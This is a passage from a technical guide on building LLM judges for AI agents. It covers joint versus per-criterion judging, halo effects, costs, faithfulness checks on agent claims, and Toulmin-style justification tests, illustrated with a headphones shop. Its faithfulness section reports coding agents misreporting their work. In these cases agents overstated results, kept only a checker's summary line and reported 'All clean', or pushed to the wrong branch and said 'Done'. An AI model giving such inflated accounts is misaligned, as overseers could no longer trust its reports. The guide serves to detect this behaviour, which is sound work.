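The cause of the drop is also unclear. With one criterion per call, these models scored between 81% and 84% on the full set of coding runs, so a loss of 30 points takes them close to 50%. A judge would score 50% by guessing or by passing everything. Some of the verdicts were random, because Peng and colleagues assigned random labels to replies that their software couldn't read. A joint reply has to return every verdict in a strict format under the right identifier. If the judges often got the format wrong,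 part of the loss came from formatting errors rather than divided attention.

A developer who sees a similar drop should count the unreadable replies first. A simpler output format might fix those without any extra calls.

### A small judge that passed too much

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared joint and separate judging for two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each judge assessed two small models' answers to medical and scientific questions, giving eight settings. Joint judging lowered accuracy in seven of them, mostly for the 3B judge.

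In joint calls, the 3B judge became more lenient. It passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those that the answer didn't meet. Its explanations often failed to support its verdicts. It passed more criteria at every position in the list than in separate calls, but the increase was much larger at the beginning and in the middle than near the end. With a judge like this, moving a criterion up the list could raise its pass rate.

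Leniency also makes it harder to tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues used the judges' total scores as rewards for training other models. On science questions, the 3B judge gave two answers to the same question identical scores 26–33% of the time in separate calls and 57–64% of the time in joint calls. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose far less, from 29–33% to 33–36%. Models trained on separate verdicts scored higher than those trained on joint verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, often by small margins.

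The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. The 3B judge is also much weaker than anything a team would need to use in late 2026. The larger judge had much less trouble with joint calls, so current models may not have the 3B judge's problems.

### Three newer judges on short texts

The largest comparison found no general advantage for separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three fast, lower-priced models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model made 5,003 judgments with one criterion per call, then made them again with the whole rubric in one call. They divided the material, which ranged from chemistry answers to chatbot dialogues, into nine sets drawn from seven public benchmarks with human labels. With three models and nine sets, there were 27 comparisons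 between the two methods.

Only four showed a clear difference, meaning that the 95% margin of error excluded zero:

| Judge and material | Accuracy with separate calls | Change with a joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, learners' essays | 14.1% | +5.9 points |
| Gemini, learners' essays | 29.8% | +6.1 points |
| Luna, long answers to questions | 71.6% | −5.3 points |
| Gemini, assistant replies | 54.6% | −4.5 points |

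In 16 of the other comparisons, the results ruled out a difference of more than about 5 points. The remaining seven were too uncertain to support a conclusion. With 27 comparisons, one or two will seem to show a clear difference by chance. After the main correction for this, only the two gains on essays remained significant, and both favour joint judging.

Despite those gains, joint judging still isn't a good way to grade essays. Both judges were too harsh in both modes, and Luna matched the human score only about a fifth of the time even after improving. Its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

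Across all nine sets, joint judging was 1.5 points more accurate for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Without the essays, it was 0.5 points less accurate for Luna, 0.7 less accurate for Gemini and 1.2 more accurate for DeepSeek, but these three differences were all within the margin of error.

#### Comparing the change with a rerun

Many individual verdicts did change. Rao and Callison-Burch sent about a tenth of the joint requests a second time to find out how many would have changed anyway.

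| Judge | Verdicts that differed between modes | Verdicts that differed when the joint call was repeated | Extra change between modes, on the repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

More than half of the apparent effect of changing modes was ordinary inconsistency. A developer who tries both modes on the same runs and sees a quarter of the verdicts change could easily attribute all of the change to the mode. Running one mode twice on the same runs shows how much change to expect from inconsistency alone.

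The extra change was still real for all three judges. As in the interference study, putting the criteria together altered some verdicts without making them less accurate overall. The true effect could be somewhat smaller than the one in the table, because the two modes were run eight days apart and the companies may have updated their models in between.

These results don't contradict those of Peng and colleagues, because the texts were much shorter. In the seven sets that used graded scales, the longest text had 1,114 words, and none of the material was an agent's run with tool calls. Both studies found little or no average loss on shorter material, and Peng and colleagues found the large losses only on records of about 49,000 tokens.

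### The halo audit

If a halo effect links a judge's scores, scoring each property in a separate call should weaken that link. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on essays as part of a preregistered audit, with the hypotheses and most of the analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills, using one call per essay to score all five.

Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so a correlation between the five scores doesn't prove a halo. The audit used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's harshness and the difficulty of each skill. It then measured how strongly the remaining differences in scores were related, where 0 would mean no halo.

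The judges averaged 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters. The audit had set a margin of 0.10 in advance, and the result exceeded it by only 0.016. But the human raters had scored different essays, in English, on different qualities. When the judges scored those same English essays on the same qualities, the result reversed:

| Essays | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
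| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures are higher here because of the statistical model. Human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only them, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges, using the same human scores. The audit therefore warns against comparing halo between studies that use different tasks or statistical models, and applies this warning to its own preregistered comparison. It does not determine whether judges have more halo than people.

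Comparing the two modes on the same essays avoids most of this difficulty. In a later, exploratory test, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays with a separate call for each skill. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This is the best direct evidence that separate calls reduce halo.

A weaker halo doesn't guarantee that scores will be closer to people's, though. Luna and Gemini became more accurate on essays when they scored all the qualities together. The two results are compatible because they came from different judges and essays.

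### What separate calls cost

Separate calls cost less than the number of calls suggests. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, they required 4.9 times as many requests, but the bills rose much less:

| Judge | Separate calls | Joint calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Most of the cost came from the judges' output, including their hidden reasoning, and a judge has to write something about each criterion in either mode. Caching also reduced costs for Luna and DeepSeek. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store it and charge less to read it again. Without this discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint ones. The cost ratio also depends on the number of criteria. For Gemini, it ranged from 1.33 on medical replies with about two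 criteria each to 2.47 on dialogues with ten.

Reading the record of a long agent run can cost far more than writing the verdicts, so the order of the prompt matters. Because Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, their requests differed before the text began, and the provider could reuse little more than the general instructions. If the record comes first and the criterion last, the provider can reuse the record too.

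Suppose five criteria apply to a coding run of 49,400 tokens. Luna's provider charged $0.25 per million tokens to read new text and store it. Going by the bill, it charged about $0.02 per million to read stored text. Reading the record would then cost:

- 1.2 cents in one joint call
- 6.2 cents in five separate calls with the criterion first
- 1.6 cents in five separate calls with the record first.

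The last figure holds only if the later calls arrive while the record is still in the cache and all five judges read the same record. Judges given different evidence can share less of the cache, but they have less to read. For example, the responsiveness judge at the headphones shop needs only two short messages.

A failed request can also lose more verdicts in joint mode. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts from five failed joint calls, compared with nine verdicts from nine failed separate calls.

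A developer who can't afford an LLM for every run could consider a decision model, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Jev, a decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, judged all 5,003 items for about six cents, with the whole rubric in each request. It was clearly more accurate than LLM judges making separate calls in 4 of 27 comparisons and clearly less accurate in 4. Its verdicts are harder to check because it can't quote its evidence.

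### Choosing a mode

| | Favours separate calls | Favours a joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The criteria need different material | The criteria need the same material |
| Record length | Tens of thousands of tokens | Up to a few thousand tokens |
| Judge strength | A small model, or one that becomes lenient with several criteria | A recent model that does equally well in both modes |
| Number of criteria | Four or more on a long record | Two or three, or more on a short text if a test shows no loss |
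| Budget | Caching keeps the extra cost low, or mistakes are expensive | The record is long and the provider can't cache it |

The best-supported reason to use separate judges is the length of the record. All six models that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy on long coding runs when one call covered four or five criteria. The number of criteria seems to matter less by itself. On short dialogues with ten criteria each, the three newer judges showed no clear difference between judging the criteria together and judging them separately, though the test included only 25 dialogues.

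A tight budget favors judging all the criteria in one joint call, but a long record favors separate calls. When both apply, it's worth having code select the part of the record relevant to each criterion before resorting to a joint call. Each separate call then costs less, and the judge has less to search.

The headphones shop should make three separate calls because the three questions need different evidence. Accuracy alone wouldn't justify this, since the shop's runs are short and a recent model would probably judge all three properties about equally well in one call or three. All three calls can go to the same model, though it could still make the same mistake in each.

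One call can cover criteria that need the same evidence. For example, if the shop later adds a faithfulness criterion about the fee, the judge will need the same order record and policy as for the timing criterion. Before combining the two, the shop should judge a set of labelled runs with separate calls and again with a joint call, then repeat one of these methods. It can use the joint call if switching methods changes recall and the false-alarm rate no more than repeating the same method does.

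## Judging whether claims are faithful to the evidence

The order record gives 10 March as the headphones' delivery date. Suppose the courier entered the wrong date and the parcel arrived on 14 March. An agent that tells the customer 10 March is faithful to the record, even though the date is wrong. If the agent guessed 14 March, its answer would be correct but unfaithful, because it had no evidence for that date. The shop has to fix the first problem in its records and the second in its agent, so a faithfulness judge needs to distinguish them. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that works well in a prompt: would an ordinary reader agree that the claim is true *according to the document*?

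### From a reply to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims that evidence could settle, leaving out greetings, questions and opinions.
2. Find the parts of the evidence that bear on each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Combine the marks into one result for the reply.

The "tomorrow" reply to the headphones customer splits into ten claims:

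| | Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer can return the headphones | Order record, policy, date of the refund | Supported |
| 2 | They arrived on 10 March | Order record | Supported |
| 3 | The return window is 30 days | Policy | Supported |
| 4 | The customer is within the window | Order record, policy, date of the refund | Supported |
| 5 | The shop keeps a 15% fee on opened items | Policy | Supported |
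| 6 | The agent has issued a refund | Refund result | Supported |
| 7 | The refund is $102 | Refund result | Supported |
| 8 | The customer paid $120 | Order record | Supported |
| 9 | The refund is the price less the fee | Order record, policy, refund result | Supported |
| 10 | The money will arrive tomorrow | Policy | Not addressed |

The policy sets a limit of 10 working days, so tomorrow is possible, but the agent has no grounds to promise it. If the agent had written "in six weeks at the earliest", the policy would contradict the claim. Both claims count as unsupported, but a contradicted claim often means that the agent misread something, while an unaddressed one often means that it made something up.

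The simplest way to combine the marks is to take the share of claims that the evidence supports. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives a formula equivalent to

F = (1/n) Σ s_i

where n is the number of checkable claims and s_i is 1 if the evidence supports claim i and 0 if it doesn't. The idea dates from 2023, when Min and colleagues' FActScore split model-written biographies into short facts and checked them against Wikipedia. RAGAS, from the same year, applied it to answers based on retrieved documents.

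If a reply makes no checkable claims, n is zero and the formula is undefined. Khatchadourian recommends reporting that condition instead of giving a perfect score. If such replies got perfect scores, an agent that answered every customer with "Could you tell me more?" would have a perfect faithfulness average. A pass-or-fail criterion can still pass such a reply, because nothing in it is unfaithful, but the shop should count these passes separately.

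A claim about a policy the agent never opened counts as unsupported. The average should exclude replies marked "cannot assess" because the judge's prompt lacked evidence the agent had.

### One bad claim in ten

The "tomorrow" reply gets a high score of 9/10, or 0.9, even though it gets the payment date wrong. That date is one of the two things the customer asked about, and the money could take two weeks. A reply that gets the payment date right but puts the delivery on 11 March also scores 0.9, though the customer is still within the return window and loses nothing by the mistake.

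The average has two other weaknesses. First, an agent can raise its score by padding. Ten more true statements about the order would lift the "tomorrow" reply to 0.95. Second, the score depends on how finely someone splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Splitting the shop's fee claim into three, for the existence of the fee, its size and the items it covers, would raise the score of the same reply to 11/12, or 0.92.

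Under a stricter rule, the reply fails if any material claim lacks support in the evidence. A claim is material if believing it could change what the customer does or expects to receive. At the headphones shop, the material claims are about whether the customer can return the item, whether the agent has issued the refund, how much the refund is and when the money will arrive. The "tomorrow" reply fails under this rule, but the reply with the wrong delivery date passes because that date isn't material.

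The shop should write the list of material subjects into the criterion, because a judge left to decide what matters will set its own standard. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives its faithfulness judge examples of minor faults, such as a small embellishment that doesn't change any decision. A conversation with only minor faults can still pass.

The average is still useful for comparing two versions of an agent over many runs, provided the same method splits both sets of replies. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a single reply is good enough to send.

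### ParaAgent's rules at the headphones shop

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained an agent to find and use unfamiliar tools, with an LLM judge scoring its answers. The judge's prompt contains one of the more careful published definitions of faithfulness. This is how its main rules apply to the shop:

| Rule | At the headphones shop |
|---|---|
| Count each distinct material claim that the answer presents as coming from the tools. Count repeats once. | Promising the money tomorrow in two places is one fault. |
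| The results must support the claim's subject, source, date, value, status and important qualifiers. | "Within 10 days" fails because it drops "working". |
| An answer may faithfully report a tool result that is wrong or incomplete. | "They arrived on 10 March" passes even if the courier entered the wrong date. |
| A missing result doesn't prove that a particular error occurred, or why. | If the refund tool returns nothing, "your bank declined the refund" fails. |
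| Omissions and refusals don't count against faithfulness. | The reply with no payment date passes. |
| An answer with no material claim from the tools passes. | "Could you send me your order number?" passes. |

The judge answers "yes" if the results support every claim, "partial" if they support at least half, and "no" if they support fewer. Yue and colleagues count "partial" as a failure, so an answer with nine of its ten claims supported still fails. In training, an answer that is otherwise complete and well evidenced scores 1.5 points if it is faithful and 0 if it isn't.

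The shop would need to change Yue and colleagues' rule that excludes the agent's own calculations and other statements from checking unless the answer presents them as coming from the tools. Under that rule, an agent could get the fee wrong, or promise a voucher that doesn't exist, and still pass. A customer will rely on both statements whether or not the agent mentions its source, so the shop's judge should check every factual statement about the order, the policy, the refund, or what the agent has done or will do.

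### Claims that are hard to check

The clearest examples of hard cases come from coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations between developers and agents for cases in which a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of the reports described real edits and tests that had passed, which made the false part easy to miss.

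#### Several results in one claim

Checking claim 9 in the headphones reply requires the price, the fee and the refund amount. A judge that looks for a single matching passage would wrongly mark the claim "not addressed", so the prompt should allow several pieces of evidence to together support a claim.

Those pieces must also concern the same thing at the same time. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it tested the previous version of the software because the new one hadn't started yet.

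#### Inferences

Another agent reported that installing packages had generated *package-lock.json*. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the installer normally creates that file, but their automatic detector flagged it because no later step confirmed that the file existed.

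Claims about causes need more evidence. One agent trying to fix silent audio playback stated that a particular component produced a silent stream. A helper agent had only suggested this as a possibility, and no test had isolated the component.

A workable rule is to accept the normal result of a recorded step but require direct evidence for a cause. If the refund tool returns "success", the agent can write "I have refunded $102". If the tool returns "failed", the agent can't add "because your card has expired". (Whether a true reason is enough to justify a decision is a separate question, for the justification judge.)

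#### Units, dates and rounding

Khatchadourian gives the example of a claim that an account exceeded its limit. To check that claim, a judge needs the account's value, the limit that applied, and the units and timing of both.

The criterion also has to state how much rounding to allow. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found benchmark items that people couldn't settle because the document gave 1,000.3 and the claim gave 1,000. The shop could require exact amounts of money but accept "about three weeks ago" for a delivery 23 days earlier. The judge also needs the date of the reply to check words like "tomorrow".

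#### "I found nothing"

"I found no other orders" and "You have no other orders" need different evidence. An empty search result supports the first, but it supports the second only if the search covered all the customer's orders. A search that timed out supports neither, so the record has to show whether the search failed or returned no results.

An agent can also filter out the evidence of a problem before reading it. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent ran a code checker but kept only the summary line of the output, which gave the number of files checked. It then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages. The judge should check whether the search or test could have revealed the problem, as well as whether it did.

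#### Actions taken and promised

The claim "I have refunded $102" is supported only if the record shows that the refund succeeded, since a call to the refund tool may have failed. The record must also show that the agent acted on the right target. One coding agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the user had requested.

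*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for answers that offer or claim an action that none of the agent's tools can perform. If the headphones agent writes "I'll email you when the money arrives" but has no email tool, a judge can't detect the fault from the order record and the policy. The shop should add the list of available tools to the faithfulness judge's evidence. Promises need particular attention because judges can miss invented ones even with the whole record, as Mohammadi's step-checking judge did in most cases.

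### Errors in splitting the text

A judge can mark every claim correctly and still reach the wrong result if the claims extracted from a reply don't match what it said. Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to test four ways of extracting claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers. These included SAFE, which builds on FActScore's prompt, and their own method, Claimify.

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured |
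|---|---|---|
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |

GPT-4o also did the scoring, though Metropolitansky and Larson agreed with most of its decisions in the samples they reviewed. The two columns correspond to different errors by the judge. When an extracted claim doesn't follow from the text, the judge may blame the agent for something it never wrote. The judge also can't catch a fault in a detail that the extraction leaves out. VeriScore rarely distorted the text but missed 44% of the checkable details. If it shortened the headphones promise to "The money will reach you", the judge would pass the reply.

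Splitting can also remove context that a claim depends on. If an agent correctly says that the shop keeps a 15% fee on opened items only, the split claim "The shop keeps a 15% fee" is false. Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of their original benchmark items, mainly because the statement was unclear or could not be verified alone. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" referred to.

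Claimify drops a sentence if it can't tell which of two meanings the writer intended. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized". This avoids guessing, but dropping an ambiguous sentence from an agent's reply could hide a fault. The shop should mark the sentence "cannot assess" and have someone read it. It can drop sentences with nothing to check. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as factual claims can penalise a model unfairly.

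Short replies may not need this kind of splitting. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 break benchmark claims into smaller facts before ten different checkers judged them. None of the average scores changed by more than half a point out of 100. This suggests that code could number the sentences in the headphones reply, and the judge could then give a verdict on each while seeing the whole reply for context. The result doesn't show that a judge can assess a long report in one go, because the original claims were already separate items.

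Fixing the list in advance also prevents the judge from skipping a claim. The judge prompt in *Loyal Agents* (2026) lists each of the agent's reasons with an identifier and its exact text. The judge must assess every reason once, without adding, removing, merging or splitting any. For each reason, it may use only the evidence the agent cited. This restriction suits agents that cite their sources. The headphones agent doesn't, so its judge should search the whole evidence base.

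### How well judges check claims against documents

For a time, small trained checkers seemed to match the best large models at this task. Tang and colleagues released MiniCheck in 2024, along with LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 sets of human-labelled claims and documents. MiniCheck's largest version, with 7 billion parameters, performed about as well as GPT-4o.

Seo and colleagues then examined the labels of 1,749 items they had collected from LLM-AggreFact and three other sets, and found that 9.1% of the items were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. MiniCheck ranked second of nine models with the original labels and fifth after the corrections. The correction process may have favoured large models, because people rechecked an item only if at least one large model had disagreed with its label. But MiniCheck's weakness on claims that combine several facts also appeared on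 the corrected set.

In December 2025, Si and colleagues ran their own comparison using corrected labels. The scores are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The costs are for 1,200 checks.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
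| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

Si and colleagues' own model, FaithLens, matched GPT-5.2 for less than a hundredth of the cost, and it also writes an explanation. GPT-5.2 is now several versions old, so these figures don't show how today's best models would compare, but they do show that results based on GPT-4o or MiniCheck are out of date. One such result is the leaderboard comparison in *HalluGuard* (2025), where a small checker, Granite Guardian 3.3, narrowly beat GPT-4o.

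Scores also vary widely between kinds of text, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5.2 scored 93.5 on one set and 72.7 on a set of news summaries. A benchmark score of 86 is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker would do on refund replies.

### How well judges check agents' claims

The most relevant test for agents comes from Yang and colleagues. They annotated 435 work reports, sampled separately from the cases that users had challenged, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). They then gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, the reports and the records of the work. In one version, the prompt simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the other, called FaithDetector, the model identified the checkable claims, compared each with the record, and looked for the types of fault that the earlier cases had revealed. The published rates correspond to these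 counts:

| Prompt | Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | Faithful claims flagged (of 1,872) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 289 (60%) | 78 (4.2%) |
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2.2%) |

With FaithDetector, the same model caught 132 more faults than with a plain request, and raised about half as many false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The model caught this false claim only when it used FaithDetector.

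The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list of fault types and how much from checking claim by claim. All the reports came from one collection of coding conversations, and the test left out claims the annotators couldn't settle. The result is still strong evidence against relying on a one-line request, even with a very capable model.

Other tests gave much lower scores. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could find faults that software had planted in agent runs. Half the runs were sound, so a judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, where two of the models scored exactly 50%. The planted faults were subtle and included invented premises and wrong tool arguments as well as misreported results. The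 models were also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gap between this result and Yang and colleagues'.

Yue and colleagues checked their judge against human faithfulness labels on 100 runs. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters agreed with the labels on 83 runs, and a newer 27-billion-parameter model agreed on 76. They don't report recall and false alarms separately, so the errors could be mostly missed problems or mostly false alarms.

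*MCAIR* (2026) compares judges that saw only an agent's final report with judges that also saw some or all of the run. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, adding the last part of the run raised F1 from 0.62–0.68 to 0.70–0.77, depending on which model had acted as the agent. Adding the full run helped no more than that. GPT-4o mini gained less, and for one agent it did worse with the full run than with the report alone. This fits the earlier evidence that judges need the record but can lose track of a long one. *MCAIR*'s proposed method, which reads the agent's internal activity instead of its text, scored higher (0.79–0.80), but it requires access to the model's internals.

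#### Training a small checker

A small model can do very well if its training data closely resemble the replies it will check. Ivanov and colleagues tested answers written after an agent had already called the right tool. Some were sound, and the rest contradicted the tool's result, added unsupported content or claimed an impossible action. The scores below are average F1 over these four types of answer:

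| Checker | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on answers based on documents | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on *ToolHACE* | 95.4 |

The last figure probably overstates how well the checker would work on a real service. Its training and test answers came from the same process, in which models and software edited many of them to add faults. That process can leave clues to which answers are faulty. In an early version, 99% of the answers claiming an impossible action ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues removed that clue and another based on length, but there may be others. The same model's average fell to 46.6 on a Russian version of the test.

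Qiu and colleagues also trained two small models on examples with planted faults. Both got better at judging new examples with planted faults but worse on a separate set of agent runs. A team that wants to train a small model as a cheap checker would therefore need labelled replies from its own agent, with some held out for testing.

Worked examples in the prompt are a cheaper option, but their effect is unpredictable. They helped 11 of the 12 large models in Seo and colleagues' test on documents. In the *ToolHACE* test, they lowered the average score of each of the three prompted models by 1 to 9 points.

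#### Small error rates add up

The strict rule fails a reply for a single unsupported claim, so it also fails a sound reply for a single false alarm. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims. If a judge for the headphones shop did the same, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly fail

1 − 0.978¹⁰ = 20%

of sound replies with ten claims. Real errors tend to cluster in the same replies, so the true figure would probably be lower. If only the four material claims can fail the reply, the figure drops to about 9%. The shop can reduce it further by having a person look at the quoted evidence before acting on a fail, which takes seconds for a reply of this length.

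## Judging whether the reasons justify the decision

A faithfulness judge should pass the loyalty reply, because everything in it matches the record. The fault is in the word "so" in the sentence "You have been a loyal customer for six years, so we can accept them." A justification judge checks whether, under the policy, six years of loyalty is a reason to accept them.

### What a justified decision is not

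The loyalty reply gives a true reason for a correct decision, but the reason doesn't justify the decision. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) categorizes a similar mistake as "Right Conclusion from Incomplete Premise(s)".

A justified decision can also be wrong. If the courier's record was mistaken and the parcel had arrived on 1 March, the return was two days late, but the agent's reason was still good enough given the evidence it had.

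The stated reasons can also justify the decision without having led the model to it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even when every step of a model's reasoning is consistent, observation alone can't distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. Researchers have to intervene, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler, then checking whether the answer changes.

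Asking the model for fuller reasons doesn't solve the problem. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 classified the sentiment of 100 texts. When the prompt told it to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3. The longer justification would have looked more thorough to a reader, but the study's measure of how much the answer depended on individual steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

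*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compared models' reasoning before a verdict on a moral dilemma with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model that could be compared, the two used different types of argument in at least 20% of the dilemmas. Part of the difference may not be real, because an LLM judge classified the arguments and some companies supply only a summary of the reasoning. Even so, the shop should never treat a pass from its justification judge as evidence of why the agent accepted the return, because a pass describes only the reply.

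### The parts of a justification

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of an everyday argument. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the data and his nationality is the claim. The warrant is the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, which permits the step from the data to the claim. The backing is the nationality laws, which give the warrant its authority.

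The argument needs the qualifier "presumably" because some facts would defeat it. Toulmin calls these facts the rebuttal. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* quotes the two in his example: Harry's parents might both have been aliens, or Harry might have become a naturalised American.

Separating the parts of an argument makes it easier to locate a disagreement. *GroundWork* (2026) notes that a reader can accept the evidence and still question the warrant. That is the right response to the loyalty reply, which has evidence and a claim but no warrant in the policy.

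Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair (1977), and later Trudy Govier, developed criteria for judging such arguments. As Henselmans and colleagues summarise Govier's version, the reasons must be acceptable, meaning reasonable to believe, and relevant to the conclusion. Together, they must also give adequate grounds for the conclusion, which this section calls sufficiency.

Irrelevant reasons are never sufficient, and relevant ones sometimes aren't either. Suppose the agent had written "We take back opened items, so we can accept them." That is true, and relevant because some shops refuse opened items, but it isn't sufficient because it leaves out when the headphones arrived.

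The faithfulness judge already checks whether the reasons match the record, so the justification judge can assume they do and focus on whether they are relevant and sufficient.

### The test

These ideas lead to a test with five steps:

1. Identify the decision.
2. List the reasons the reply gives for it, without adding any.
3. Find the rule in the policy that connects each reason to the decision.
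4. Assume the reasons are true, and ask whether they are enough under that rule.
5. Look in the record and the policy for anything that defeats them.

For step 4, the reasons are enough if the policy allows the decision in every case where they are true and no exception applies. A quick way to check is to keep the stated reasons and change other facts about the case. Here is the test on three possible reasons for accepting the headphones:

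| Step | "They arrived on 10 March, so you are within our 30-day return window" | "We take back opened items" | "You have been a loyal customer for six years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery | The shop accepts opened items, less a 15% fee | None |
| Enough? | Yes | No, this would also be true 50 days after delivery | No, no rule makes it count |
| Defeated? | No, the record shows no exception | Not needed | Not needed |
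| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The judge can see from the order record that the headphones arrived 23 days ago, so it may use that fact to justify the decision in the loyalty reply, even though the agent didn't give it as a reason. The prompt should tell the judge to assess only whether the reasons the agent gave are good enough.

#### Rules the judge makes up

An LLM judge can also go wrong at step 3 by filling in a rule that the reasoning leaves out. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution to a logic puzzle that concluded something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers. The puzzle included a rule linking those facts, but the solution didn't cite it. The LLM judges accepted the step, although a formal checker rejected it.

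That much leniency is fine for a customer reply, which doesn't have to quote the policy. But the judge may support a reason with a rule the policy doesn't contain, such as "shops may make exceptions for good customers". To pass a reason, the judge should have to quote the policy clause that makes it valid. If there isn't one, it should write "none".

Choosing from the policy's clauses is also easier than working out an unstated rule. *WarrantScore* (2026) reports an earlier study in which two experts found 61.7% of GPT-4's reconstructed warrants acceptable, compared with 45.5% of those written by people.

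#### Conditions and exceptions

Step 5 shouldn't require the agent to rule out every exception in its reply. If the policy bars returns of clearance items, the agent doesn't need to tell each customer that their headphones weren't on clearance. But if the order record shows that the headphones were on clearance, the 30-day reason doesn't justify the return, even though it is true and would normally be enough.

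The shop therefore has to separate the conditions a reply must address from the exceptions that matter only when they apply. Otherwise, a strict judge could fail almost every short reply.

Henselmans and colleagues search for exceptions by asking "critical questions" that suit the type of argument. For a decision based on a rule, the shop's judge could check whether the rule covers this item, whether another rule overrides it, and whether the record triggers an exception.

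### When the policy is ambiguous

Now suppose the customer writes on 8 April, 29 days after delivery, but can't post the headphones until 12 April, which is day 33. The agent replies, "You contacted us within 30 days of delivery, so we can accept them." The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but its policy doesn't specify whether the customer has to ask or send the item back within that time. The agent's reason is enough only if the customer just has to ask by then.

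O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, built an audit for this kind of problem at Reddit, where volunteer moderators apply written rules to posts. An LLM receives the post, the rules and a proposed decision. It has to cite a rule before it gives a verdict, and say whether the opposite decision could also be defended. It then places the decision at one of three levels:

| Level | Meaning | At the headphones shop |
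|---|---|---|
| Robustly defensible | A rule clearly authorises the decision | Accepting the return on day 23 |
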